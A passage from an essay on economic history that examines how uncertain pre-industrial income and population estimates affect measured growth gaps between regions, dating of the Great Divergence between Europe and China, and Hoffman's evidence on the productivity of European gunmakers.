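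David Roodman, who wrote Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, argued instead that nobody in the debate was saying clearly what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any data if its author may dismiss every miss as an error, so a proper test needs rules for what errors are allowed. If a curve predicts too low a population in every year after 1950, for instance, the misses are not random and the curve is wrong. Roodman had built a model in which random shocks in one period affect growth in later ones. When he fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He took this as a sign that growth might have sped up in episodes rather than smoothly.

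Roodman also thought that Garfinkel was testing too strict a version of the hypothesis. In Kremer's version, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate. Roodman estimated that doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.55, an increase of about 46%, which is still hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel agreed that the weaker claim was more important. His own test on population data up to 1700 had put this exponent between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both steady exponential growth (an exponent of zero) and fairly strong acceleration. He gave the result little weight either way because the data were so bad.

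Garfinkel's caution seems right for the period before 1500. Roodman's methods can cope with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with figures that somebody drew to follow a curve. Roodman himself acknowledged that, with data this poor, it isn't obvious that sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than verbal argument. Still, nobody seems to dispute that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than before it, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes.

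### From an uncertain ratio to an uncertain growth gap

Claims about relative power need ratios between regions, and scholars have sometimes guessed these ratios from even less evidence than they had for the incomes themselves. *Quantifying Roman economic performance by means of proxies* (2014) criticises a graph by the economist Robert Lucas of incomes in leading economies since 200 BC. Lucas inferred that incomes differed little between ancient societies. One of his reasons was that Herodotus and Marco Polo did not remark on large differences. He also thought that Adam Smith had mentioned none, but Smith wrote that British peasants were far better housed than African kings.

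Suppose historians are sure that region A had twice the GDP per head of region B in 1800. They think the two were equal in 1500, but the 1500 ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Running the earlier formula for ratios backwards gives the growth gap. If the regions were equal in 1500, A's GDP per head grew 0.23 percentage points a year faster than B's. If A was already 1.5 times as rich as B, the gap was 0.10 points. If B was 1.5 times as rich as A, the gap was 0.37 points.

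If the ratio between two regions in 1500 is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the gap between their growth rates from 1500 to 1800 is uncertain by about 0.14 percentage points a year in either direction (the logarithm of 1.5 divided by 300). That is more than the world economy's growth rate in the centuries before 1570, about 0.12% a year on Christiano's list, and as large as many of the gaps that historians claim for this period. If a historian claims that one region outgrew another by 0.1 points a year between 1500 and 1800, the other region could therefore have grown faster. If the ratio for 1800 is also uncertain, by a factor of 1.25, the possible error rises to about 0.21 points when both errors are in the same direction.

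The same sum for other errors and periods gives the following uncertainties, in percentage points a year:

| Starting ratio wrong by a factor of | Over 100 years | Over 300 years | Over 1,500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Estimates of average growth gaps are much more accurate over long periods, but long-run averages don't show when the gap opened. Measuring how fast power shifted requires estimates over short periods, which are the least accurate. Estimates of growth in total output also include the error in population. If a population estimate were wrong by a factor of twenty, the size of the disagreement over the Americas in 1492, estimated growth over three centuries would be off by a full percentage point a year.

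### Evidence that holds up better

Large ratios remain large despite errors of this size. Modern Italy's GDP per head is about 26 times the database's figure for Roman Italy. If the Roman figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the true ratio lies between 17 and 39, and either would support much the same view of industrialisation. A threefold gap between two regions in the same year would likewise remain at least twofold. Kremer's comparison of isolated lands relies on large differences like these. But with the same error, a region estimated to be 30% richer than another could have been 13% poorer.

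Measuring wages in grain avoids converting them to dollars. It requires only a wage and a grain price from the same place and time, and the result is easy to understand. The Roman wages of 3.6 to 3.8 kg of wheat a day fall in the middle of the 2.7 to 5 kg range for most ancient and medieval economies. But most people before 1800 farmed for themselves and earned no wage, or earned one for only part of the year, so a labourer's pay may be a poor guide to what the average family lived on.

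Archaeologists can estimate a city's population from the area it covered, which is hard to do for scattered farms. Scheidel calls urban numbers "marginally less hopeless" than rural ones, and cites a recent estimate of 13.4 million people, give or take about 2 million, in Roman towns of 5,000 or more. That margin is about 15%, whereas estimates of the whole empire's population differ threefold. The urban estimate depends on a new method for inferring population from ruins, which may turn out to be flawed. Large cities are also a rough sign of a state's strength, because someone had to extract a surplus from farmers to feed them.

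States kept closer track of their own spending than of their subjects' incomes. One modern estimate puts the Roman imperial budget at about 800 million sesterces after the year 84, and another at about 900 million around 150. Earlier scholars' estimates of the whole economy in the year 14 ranged from 9 billion to 21 billion. Soldiers had to be paid and fed, so armies left pay lists and supply accounts, and navies had good reason to list their ships. Historians can use these records to measure military capacity directly, without estimating GDP. Pay lists can overstate the number of soldiers, because officers sometimes drew pay for men who had died or deserted. Figures for enemy forces are usually the least reliable, because the winning side had an incentive to inflate them, yet for many battles they are the only figures that exist.

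## How quickly did regions grow apart before industrialisation?

Some of the widest gaps took the longest to open, between lands that had no contact. At the end of the last ice age, around 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and drowned the land bridges between Siberia and Alaska and between Australia and Tasmania. From then until about 1500, the peoples of the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions.

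### Lands cut off by the sea

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used this separation to test his theory of growth. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster. Before modern times, however, better technology mostly made populations larger rather than richer, because they grew until food was scarce again. If both assumptions hold, a region that started with more people should have supported more people per square kilometre by 1500.

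In *More people, more ideas*, Collins reports that Kremer compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland, and found that population density rose with land area. The inhabitants of Flinders had died out some time after the sea isolated them. Technology followed the same order. In a passage that Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes, Kremer ranks the Old World first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia, and Tasmania, which lacked boomerangs and bone needles.

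Round figures are enough to estimate the growth gaps. If about 400 million people lived on the Old World's 85 million square kilometres in 1500, its density was 4.7 people per square kilometre. Estimates for the Americas range from about 10 million to 100 million people on 42 million square kilometres, so the Old World was between two and twenty times as dense. If the two were equally dense when the seas rose, the Old World's population grew faster by 0.006 to 0.026 percentage points a year over the next 11,500 years, and it took between 2,700 and 11,500 years to become twice as dense as the Americas. Australia may have had between 300,000 and a million people, which would make the Old World 36 to 120 times as dense and the growth gap 0.03 to 0.04 points a year.

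These gaps are tiny, but all growth was slow at the time. If the Old World's population rose a hundredfold over the period, it grew only 0.04% a year, so a gap of 0.04 points means that Australia's population hardly grew. The figures are also averages, and in Kremer's model growth speeds up with population, so most of the widening would have come in the last few thousand years.

The sample is only five regions, and the lower end of the ranking is uncertain. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* gives Tasmania about 4,000 people in the eighteenth century, or 0.06 per square kilometre, which is a higher density than the lower estimate for mainland Australia.

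Jared Diamond explained the same ranking by geography in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Eurasia had most of the wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate. By his count, 13 of the 14 large mammals domesticated before modern times came from Eurasia and none from Australia. Eurasia also stretches mainly from east to west, so a crop could spread for thousands of kilometres through places with similar seasons. The Americas stretch from north to south, and maize took millennia to adapt as it spread from Mexico to what is now the north-eastern United States.

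Kremer's theory and Diamond's both put the Old World first, the Americas second and Australia third, so comparing those regions can't show which theory is right. The theories are also compatible, since farming allowed large populations to form. Tasmania is more informative because it had much the same plants and animals as south-eastern Australia, and neither had animals suitable for herding, yet Tasmanians had far fewer tools. Differences in domesticable species can't explain this, but isolation might. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history.

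Tasmania's first settlers had arrived with sophisticated toolmaking skills, so slow invention cannot fully explain their descendants' simpler tools either. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that the island's population fell below the number needed to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. When only a few people learn a hard craft from a few experts, mistakes can accumulate faster than improvements. A small population can therefore lose skills in Henrich's model, whereas in Kremer's it advances slowly. People may also give up a tool because it is no longer worth the work of making it, so a shorter list of tools does not prove that anyone forgot how to make them.

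### Three dates for the Great Divergence

Europe, India and China traded with each other and copied each other's inventions throughout this period, and all three had dense farming populations. Historians therefore compare their incomes instead of their population densities. Their dates for when north-western Europe pulled ahead, known as the Great Divergence, differ by about four centuries.

Angus Maddison's estimates put England already ahead of China in income per head by 1500. As described in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018), they have Chinese income per head rising from $450 to $600 (in 1990 international dollars, as are all the incomes below) under the Northern Song dynasty of 960 to 1127, then staying at $600 until the middle of the nineteenth century. Because Maddison assumed no growth in China after the Northern Song, the growth gap in his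 figures for the sixteenth century is the 0.31% a year he estimated for England, and newer estimates for England remove almost all of that growth.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz dated the divergence to around 1800. He compared England with the Yangzi delta, the rich region around Suzhou, Hangzhou and modern Shanghai, rather than with China as a whole, and argued that ordinary people lived about as well in both until late in the eighteenth century. On this view, the growth gap between the two regions before 1800 was close to zero. In his account, Britain escaped the limits of its land because it had convenient coal and could draw food and fibre from the Americas. Pomeranz and others who argued along these lines became known as the California School. By 2011, according to Broadberry, Guan and Li, he was moving his date for the divergence towards the first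 half of the eighteenth century.

The economic historian Robert Allen and several colleagues compared wages across cities. They priced a subsistence basket in each city, as Scheidel and Friesen did for Roman Egypt, and calculated how many a labourer's wages could buy. In the mid-eighteenth century, London labourers could buy several baskets, while those in Beijing, Canton and Suzhou could buy little more than one, about the same as labourers in the poorer cities of Italy and Germany.

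The Chinese wage series begins in 1738, when the gap already existed, so it cannot show how fast the gap opened. A threefold London lead by 1750 would imply an average growth gap of 0.31 percentage points a year if the lead had grown from nothing since 1400, or 0.73 points if it had grown only since 1600. Wages may also exaggerate the lead, since few Chinese families lived on them. Allen himself estimated that a peasant family in the Yangzi delta had about the same real income in 1820 as an English farm labourer's family.

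### National accounts for China

Broadberry, Guan and Li tried to replace Maddison's guesses with estimates from Chinese records. They estimated the output of each sector of the economy for each decade from 980 to 1840, apart from some long breaks. They calculated farm output by multiplying the cultivated area by crop yields, and estimated the output of industries and services from evidence such as salt production, the size of towns and what the government paid its soldiers and officials. They combined these series using each sector's share of the economy in 1840, when agriculture made up about two thirds.

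Comparing Chinese and British incomes requires a rate of exchange between taels, the Chinese unit of silver, and pounds. One estimate uses the prices of seven goods in 1840. Rice that cost £1 in Britain cost about half a tael in China, while iron that cost £1 in Britain cost more than 10 taels. The weighted average was 2.03 taels to the pound, compared with the 3.20 implied by silver content. At the lower rate, Chinese income per head was 24% of the British level, or $599, instead of 15% at the silver rate.

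By these estimates, China was richer than Britain in 1090, with an income of $862 against $723. Britain had caught up by 1400 and was about a quarter richer throughout the sixteenth century. In the eighteenth century, Chinese income fell from $1,089 to $654, mainly because population grew much faster than farmland or yields. British income rose from $1,563 to $2,080 over the same century.

India had fallen behind earlier. Its income per person fell from $682 in 1600 to $569 in 1800, while Britain's rose from 1.6 to 3.7 times India's. Britain's growth rate was on average 0.42 percentage points a year higher over the two centuries.

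Any late date for the Great Divergence depends on a fall in Chinese income. Hardly anyone disputes that China was poor by 1840. If its income had not fallen under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, China must have been just as poor in 1400, when Italian income was already $1,570 a head, and Europe's lead would date from the Middle Ages. Anyone who believes that China prospered in the eighteenth century and that Europe overtook it only in 1800 has to explain how Chinese income then fell to $600 a head within forty years.

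### Why compare England with the Yangzi delta?

China had about 138 million people in 1700, roughly ten times as many as Italy, 22 times as many as Great Britain and more than 70 times as many as the Netherlands. An average for a country that large includes poor dry-farming provinces as well as commercial cities, just as an average for Europe would include Russia and the Balkans. Comparing the Netherlands with all of China is therefore like comparing Europe's richest region with a whole continent.

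The Yangzi delta is a fairer match for Britain than China as a whole, though even the delta had far more people. Li Bozhong and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated that the delta's income per head in the 1820s was 54% of the Dutch level. That is about 1.75 times the Chinese average, and Broadberry, Guan and Li applied that 1.75 ratio to earlier centuries. On that basis, Britain's income per head did not pass the delta's until around 1720, though it had passed the average for China as a whole by about 1400.

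Comparing Britain with the delta rather than with all of China moves the date when Britain took the lead by three centuries. It does not change the growth gap if the delta was always 1.75 times as rich as China, because both then grew at the same rate. An error in the 1840 exchange rate would also change the date but not the growth gap, because it would raise or lower every Chinese income by the same proportion.

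The ratio probably did not stay exactly constant. Broadberry and Guan (2023), in *Regional Variation of GDP per Head within China, 1080-1850*, estimated it separately for four dates between 1400 and 1850 at 1.64, 1.52, 1.65 and 1.67. The rise from 1.52 to 1.67 over 270 years implies a growth gap of less than 0.04 percentage points a year. But they had to assume that delta farmers produced as much per head as those in the surrounding provinces, and that regional differences in yields under the Qing also applied under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). The delta's lead over its neighbours in these figures therefore comes entirely from its larger share of townspeople.

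For 1080 they estimated an income of $1,930 a head among the 1.3 million people of Kaifeng, the Northern Song capital, and the district around it. That was more than twice the Chinese average and as high as anywhere in Europe for centuries afterwards. (An earlier version, which VoxChina summarised, had $1,850.) Capitals collect other regions' taxes, though, which may partly explain the district's high income.

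The delta is the right comparison for asking whether any part of China was as advanced as England, but a poor one for judging relative power. It had no government or army of its own, and the emperor could tax and recruit from the whole country.

### Solar's corrections and the reply

In *China's GDP* (2021), the economist Peter Solar pointed out that the estimates of government output were badly wrong. They implied that the state accounted for about 35% of the economy in the early fifteenth century, when peacetime governments in Europe rarely spent more than 10%. The Ming army had at most 1.8 million soldiers among roughly 14 million adult men, so state employees would have had to earn at least two and a half times the average income for the state to reach that share. But Ming soldiers earned about as much as day labourers. Many of them also grew their own food, so the estimates probably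 counted some of their output twice, as both farming and government.

Solar's corrections lowered estimates of Chinese income by about 25% for the early Ming and 15% for the late Ming. With these corrections, estimated income in the Yangzi delta was 20 to 40% below that of Europe's richest country throughout the period, instead of level with it.

Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in a reply also called *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, accepted the criticism of the government series. They removed the costs of the royal household, which the Ming records had included, and raised their estimate of Ming farmland by 9%. Together, the revisions lowered their estimates of Ming income by an average of 13.8% and those for the Qing by only 2.3%. They maintained that the divergence began around 1700, since the estimates after 1690 had barely changed.

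Here are the incomes before and after the revision, with the delta at 1.75 times the revised Chinese average:

| Year | China, 2018 estimate | China, 2021 estimate | Yangzi delta | Britain | Netherlands | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 991 | 760 | 1,340 | 1,045 | 958 | 1,570 |
| 1500 | 852 | 790 | 1,380 | 1,068 | 1,141 | 1,408 |
| 1600 | 859 | 790 | 1,390 | 1,077 | 1,825 | 1,224 |
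| 1700 | 1,089 | 1,030 | 1,800 | 1,563 | 1,849 | 1,344 |
| 1750 | 749 | 730 | 1,270 | 1,710 | 1,877 | 1,446 |
| 1800 | 654 | 650 | 1,140 | 2,080 | 1,974 | 1,327 |

In 1600 the Netherlands was about 30% richer per person than the Yangzi delta. The gap had almost vanished by 1700, but by 1750 it was nearly 50%. Broadberry and his colleagues don't count the 1600 lead as a Great Divergence because the Netherlands was too small a part of Europe. The delta had at least ten times as many people as the Netherlands.

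All of this therefore depends on the figure for 1700. Solar doubted that Chinese income peaked then. The decades before had seen famine, a change of dynasty and a ban on sea trade, and historians who work from written sources describe a depression followed by recovery. He suspected that the population estimate for 1700 was too low. Broadberry, Guan and Li had calculated it backwards from 1750, assuming that population grew 1.27% a year. A larger population in 1700 would mean lower income per head, and the highest rival estimate would remove the peak entirely.

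Broadberry and colleagues replied that their population figures agreed with the latest work by the historian Shi Zhihong. In a further paper, again with the main title *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar complained that they had largely dismissed this part of his criticism.

The disagreement over Chinese income in 1700 matters most for judging how fast Britain and China diverged. On the revised figures, the growth gap between them averaged 0.22 percentage points a year between 1500 and 1750, whatever Chinese income was in 1700. If it did peak then, the gap was only 0.06 points until 1700 and then jumped to 0.88, which would mean two centuries of near-equality followed by a sudden break. If it was no higher than in 1620, the gap was 0.18 points until 1700 and 0.41 afterwards, which would mean a slow drift apart that later sped up.

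Solar's other, more fundamental objection was that more than 92% of the Chinese GDP series ultimately depends on only grain output and population (sometimes adjusted for the growth of towns). A similarly crude method applied to England shows income per head staying flat for six centuries, whereas the detailed English estimates triple. Broadberry and colleagues replied that England's economy had been transformed in ways that China's had not. Foreign trade, for instance, was under 1% of Chinese GDP before 1800, and China was still mostly agricultural in 1840. Their reply is reasonable for the eighteenth century, when farmland per person clearly shrank, but less convincing for the Song and Ming, when the crude method could have missed a commercial boom.

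### Growth in bursts

Goldstone (2021), a member of the California School, accepted most of these income estimates in *Dating the Great Divergence* but thought that economists had misread them. He argued that Dutch and British incomes had never grown steadily before industrialisation. They grew in short bursts, which he called efflorescences, and then stagnated for generations.

Holland, the richest Dutch province, is his clearest case. Better ships, peat fuel, land drainage and the ruin of Antwerp, Holland's main commercial rival, raised income per head by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, or 0.89% a year. Population grew by 37% over the same years. But income per head did not lastingly regain its 1590s level until the 1760s, and in 1800–07 it was only 4.4% higher than two centuries earlier.

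Income per head in Britain grew in two bursts, by 0.57% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.79% a year from 1650 to 1700, when English weavers found a large export market for lighter woollen cloth. Population fell during both. In the other half-centuries between the 1270s and the 1750s, growth averaged practically zero, and even in the first half of the eighteenth century it was only 0.18% a year.

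Goldstone disputed the figures for 1750 to 1800, which show British farm output per head rising. Three other sets of estimates, including one by Allen, show it falling by 25 to 35%. The disputed figures also imply that the British ate 84 pounds of meat per person a year around 1800, more than the average person in China ate in beef and pork in 2018. Army and prison records suggest that people born towards the end of the century were shorter than those born a few decades earlier, which does not fit with better diets. If farm output per head fell by 25%, estimated British income growth over the eighteenth century drops from about 0.29% to 0.19% a year.

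Goldstone also compared peak incomes per head. Central and northern Italy reached about $1,660 around 1450, the Netherlands and Britain had $1,700 to $1,900 in 1750, and the richest part of Song China probably had a similar income in 1020. He concluded that pre-industrial societies had a ceiling of roughly $1,800, which several reached and none exceeded by much. He defined the Great Divergence as beginning when incomes broke through this ceiling and kept rising despite population growth, which happened only around 1800.

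Broadberry (2020), in a reply also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, objected that Goldstone had confused places where income rose and then fell back with places where it rose, levelled off and later rose again, so that the gains added up. Goldstone answered that Italy's income had also stayed level for centuries without rising further.

The two are partly dating different events. A plateau is enough to preserve a lead in relative power, whether or not modern growth follows, unless a follower has its own burst of growth while the leader stagnates. Italy was twice as rich as Britain in 1300, but by 1700 Britain was 16% richer. The Dutch lead over Britain, 69% in 1600, had also disappeared by 1800.

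Neither the Dutch burst of growth nor the later British one lasted long enough to double income. At Holland's rate, doubling would have taken 78 years, but its burst lasted about 50.

### The estimates as growth gaps

The table converts each estimate into a growth gap and shows how long it would take, at that gap, for one region to go from equality to a twofold lead. Figures are for income per head unless the first column gives another measure. The rows for Solar and Goldstone apply their corrections to the revised Chinese series of 2021.

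| Estimate | Period | Growth gap (points a year) | Years to a twofold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World over the Americas (population density) | 10,000 BC–AD 1500 | 0.006–0.026 | 2,700–11,500 |
| Old World over Australia (population density) | 10,000 BC–AD 1500 | 0.03–0.04 | 1,700–2,200 |
| Maddison: England over China | 1500–1600 | 0.31 | 220 |
| Broadberry and colleagues, both versions: Britain over China | 1500–1700 | 0.06–0.07 | 1,000–1,200 |
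| Solar, if income did not peak in 1700: Britain over China | 1500–1700 | 0.18 | 400 |
| Allen: London over Chinese cities (labourers' wages) | 1400 or 1600 to 1750 | 0.31–0.73 | 95–220 |
| Pomeranz: England over the Yangzi delta | before 1800 | about 0 | never |
| Broadberry, Guan and Li: Britain over India | 1600–1800 | 0.42 | 165 |
| Broadberry and colleagues, both versions: Britain over China | 1700–1800 | 0.75–0.80 | 87–93 |
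| Solar, if income did not peak in 1700: Britain over China | 1700–1800 | 0.51 | 136 |
| Goldstone, with lower British farm output: Britain over China | 1700–1800 | 0.65 | 107 |
| Britain over China (total output) | 1700–1800 | 0.35 | 200 |
| Holland over China (total output) | 1540–1640 | 1.2 | 56 |

Most estimates for Europe and Asia before 1700 imply that a twofold lead would take centuries to develop. Regions grew apart faster in the eighteenth century, even on the lowest assumptions. Combining Solar's doubt about 1700 with Goldstone's lower British growth still leaves a growth gap of 0.42 percentage points a year, which would produce a twofold lead in about 167 years.

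Most of that speed came from China's decline. On the revised figures, Chinese income per head fell by 0.46% a year in the eighteenth century, while British income per head rose by 0.29%. If Chinese income had held steady, Britain at that rate would have needed about 240 years to go from equal income to twice China's. Japan also gained on China mostly because China declined. Japanese income per head grew only 0.2% a year in the eighteenth century, but Japan went from about a third poorer than China to more than a quarter richer, well before it had any modern industry.

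China's total output grew by more than half in the eighteenth century, even though income per head fell, because its population rose about two and a half times, from 138 million to roughly 340 million. Britain's population grew by about two thirds. China's economy was about 15 times the size of Britain's in 1700 and still about 10 times its size in 1800, although the average Briton was by then more than three times as rich as the average Chinese person.

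Holland's total output moved much faster than any of this, roughly quadrupling between 1540 and 1640. China's rose by only about 12% between 1540 and 1620, just before the wars that ended the Ming dynasty. Holland's economy therefore more than doubled in size relative to China's within a lifetime. This was possible partly because Holland was tiny. It had 337,000 people in the 1540s and never reached 900,000. Its growth also drew on trade that had previously gone through Antwerp, so some of the gain was a neighbour's loss.

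## How quickly did Europe's military capacity pull ahead?

European gunmakers raised their productivity for centuries, while incomes in Holland and Britain rose in short bursts and then stalled. The economic historian Philip Hoffman measured the gunmakers' progress in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011) and tried to explain it in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015).

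### Rulers competing for a prize

Europe's kings and princes fought one another almost constantly from the late Middle Ages until 1815. Hoffman describes these wars as a tournament, in which the winner takes a prize of land, revenue or glory and everyone else gets nothing. Rulers had learned since childhood to seek glory in war, and the king of a major state risked little personally if he lost, so they spent enormous sums on fighting. After each war the losers copied the winner's weapons, tactics and organisation, and both sides began the next war with them. Gunpowder weapons were still new, which left plenty of room to improve them by trial and error, a process economists call learning by doing.

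In a simple version of the model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth 100. War costs each a fixed 10, and each then chooses how much effort to put in. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs c1 for the first ruler and c2 for the second, including the political trouble of raising taxes. If each makes the best choice given what the other does, total effort is 100/(c1 + c2). The first ruler's expected gain, before subtracting the fixed cost, is 100 × (c2/(c1 + c2))², and the second's is the same with c1 in the numerator.

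| Rulers | Cost per unit of effort | Total effort if they fight | Expected gains before the fixed cost | Do they fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise money easily | 1 and 1 | 50 | 25 and 25 | Yes |
| Only one raises money easily | 1 and 3 | 25 | 56 and 6 | No |
| Neither raises money easily | 3 and 3 | 17 | 25 and 25 | Yes |

In Hoffman's account, western Europe had evenly matched rulers who could tax easily, and such rulers fight hard. If one ruler is much stronger, the weaker stands to gain 6 from a war that costs 10 to enter, so he gives way and neither side learns from fighting. Japan was in this position after the Tokugawa shoguns unified it around 1600, and so was China under strong dynasties. If both rulers struggle to raise money, they still go to war but put in a third as much effort. That roughly matches eighteenth-century India, where armies fought constantly and adopted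 new weapons quickly, but most of the innovations came from the West.

China fought many wars against nomads from the north, but guns were of little use against mounted archers, so Chinese armies learned little about gunpowder from these wars.

Military spending in the 1780s was over 7% of GDP in France and 12% in Britain. Because Chinese GDP is uncertain, Hoffman measures military spending per person relative to labourers' daily wages. Even if China spent all its taxes on its forces and the Europeans only half of theirs, spending per person by this measure would still have been 2.4 times the Chinese level in France and 3.2 times in Britain. But China had about thirty times Britain's population by 1800, so its total spending could have been much larger.

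### What gun prices show

Hoffman's main evidence is the price of weapons. If many small gunmakers compete, the price of a cannon will be close to what it costs to make. If that price falls relative to the wages, metal, wood and equipment that go into the cannon, gunmakers must be getting more from the same inputs. Economists call this growth in total factor productivity. Hoffman's equation is:

ln(p/w) = a − gt + s1·ln(m1/w) + s2·ln(m2/w) + …

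Here p is the weapon's price, w the wage of skilled workers, t the year, and g the rate of productivity growth. The m terms are the prices of the other inputs, each s is that input's share of total cost, and the constant a sets the starting level. If a cannon's price stayed the same for a century while the cost of its inputs rose 82%, g would be 0.6% a year.

Hoffman rarely had every price for the same year. He used long-run averages for the inputs and guessed their shares, giving half to skilled labour and dividing the rest equally. Other guesses changed the results by no more than 0.1 points. He also compared weapons with civilian goods that needed similar inputs, namely spades in England and lathing nails in France. These are the resulting growth rates, in per cent a year:

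| Weapon | Period | Compared with the cost of inputs | Compared with spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3 |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English muskets | 1620–78 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8 |

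Productivity in most pre-industrial economies grew by 0.1% a year or less. In English farming it grew by 0.2 to 0.3% a year, and in the British economy as a whole by only 0.1 to 0.35% during the industrial revolution. Over the 322 years covered by the French artillery series, growth of 0.6% a year would raise productivity almost sevenfold, while growth of 0.1% would raise it by about 40%.

Surviving prices usually date from after a weapon became common, so they miss the early years, when makers probably learned fastest. Frankfurt's records are an exception, because they include prices for some of the earliest handguns, along with the wages and copper costs of making them. They imply that productivity grew 3% a year between 1399 and 1431, faster than in British cotton textiles during the industrial revolution. The metalworkers had learned to use less copper, which was risky because early guns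 often blew up.

The data are sparse, though. The comparison with spades uses only ten prices for English cannon and seven for muskets, and on the first method the growth for French muskets is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the fall in French cannon prices came from a switch to cast iron, which cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram as bronze. Hoffman calculates that if true growth were typically 0.4% a year, there would be only a 6% chance that at least six of the seven estimates in the last column would exceed that rate. This treats the estimates as independent, but they come from two countries and two civilian yardsticks, so the real chance is higher. Still, nearly all the estimates would have to be too high for the true growth rate for weapons to be as low as the pre-industrial norm.

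Prices also leave out improvements in the weapons, so Hoffman calculated how often a French infantryman could fire successfully. Around 1600, only about 40% of the infantry had handguns, and the rest carried pikes. The handguns were matchlocks, fired with a lighted cord, and they got off about one shot a minute and misfired half the time. Averaged over all the infantry, including the pikemen, that is 0.2 successful shots a minute per soldier. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock, which made its own spark. He could fire three times a minute with a third of the shots failing, which gives 2 successful shots a minute.

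That tenfold rise equals growth of 1.5% a year. The bayonet let armies do without pikemen, which multiplied the number of guns per soldier by 2.5. Ramrods and paper cartridges tripled the rate of fire, and the flintlock added another third because it misfired less often. The calculation relies on assumed rates of fire and doesn't account for accuracy.

Hoffman's book defines gunpowder technology much more broadly, saying it "has to embrace everything that made victory more likely", including training and administration. With a definition this broad, it is hard to see what kind of victory could count against his explanation. The price evidence covers much less, but it could have shown that European gunmakers made no progress.

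### Guns in Asia

Hoffman found too few prices outside Europe to estimate growth there, but he could compare the prices of a handful of muskets. In 1619 a Chinese official who wanted the Ming army to adopt Western arms put the cost of a matchlock at 150 grams of silver. English muskets then cost about 76 grams. Measured in the food the same money would buy, Chinese handguns were three to nine times as expensive as English ones. Much of that difference is due to cheap food in China, and the highest figure may be for a special weapon. An Indian gun of 1819 cost about 1.5 times as much as a British export gun of around 1800 when measured in food, but less when measured in silver.

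Food is a reasonable measure for a ruler choosing between more guns and more soldiers, because he has to feed the soldiers. Measured in silver, the gap between China and England was only about twofold.

Trade also suggests that Europe was ahead. Weapons and military experts moved from Europe to Asia and hardly ever the other way, except that Europe bought saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, from South Asia. After Venice and its allies captured Ottoman cannon at the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian founders judged the metal too poor to reuse without adding better metal. In the seventeenth century Chinese emperors asked Jesuit missionaries to help design cannon, though the Jesuits knew the subject only from books.

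But exporting guns shows only that Europeans were better at making guns than at making other things (a comparative advantage), not that their armies would win. The Ottoman specialist Gábor Ágoston, whom Hoffman cites, thinks Europe's technical lead over the Ottomans was minimal until the late seventeenth century.

### The military revolution and its critics

In a 1955 lecture, the historian Michael Roberts argued that Europe had a military revolution between 1560 and 1660, and credited Dutch and Swedish infantry tactics. Geoffrey Parker gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Military Revolution* (1988). When cannon made tall medieval walls useless, Italian engineers built low, thick ones with angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every face of the fortress. Attackers now had to surround a town for months, which took far more men. The armies of the leading states grew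 about tenfold between 1530 and 1710, or 1.3% a year, and governments had to find the taxes and officials to support them. Parker argued that these changes, together with ships that could fire a broadside of heavy guns, explained how Europeans built overseas empires before they industrialised.

Other historians disagree about the dates. Clifford Rogers found earlier bursts of change during the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453), and Jeremy Black thinks the years after 1660 mattered more. Hoffman's figures partly support both, since the price of English cannon fell quickly before 1440 and French firing rates rose fastest after 1700.

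Tonio Andrade, a historian of China, argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that East Asia kept up with Europe for much longer than Parker thought. Volley fire, in which ranks of soldiers take turns shooting and reloading, appeared in China in the late fourteenth century and in Europe only in the 1590s. In Andrade's account, East Asian and European armies were roughly equal from about 1550 to 1700, because the Asian states fought often and quickly copied Portuguese and Dutch guns. In 1661 the Chinese warlord Zheng Chenggong landed on Taiwan with about 25,000 men, beat Dutch musketeers in open battle and took their main fort after a nine-month siege. Qing troops besieged a Russian fort at Albazin, on the Amur river, in 1685 and 1686, and Russia gave up the area in 1689.

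Andrade thinks Europeans had an advantage in bastioned forts, which could hold out for months against much larger armies, and in broadside warships. On land, China fell far behind only after about 1760. By then the Qing had defeated their most dangerous enemies, and they fought few large wars until 1839. He and Hoffman both believe that armies improve by fighting, and they mainly disagree about when East Asian armies stopped learning.

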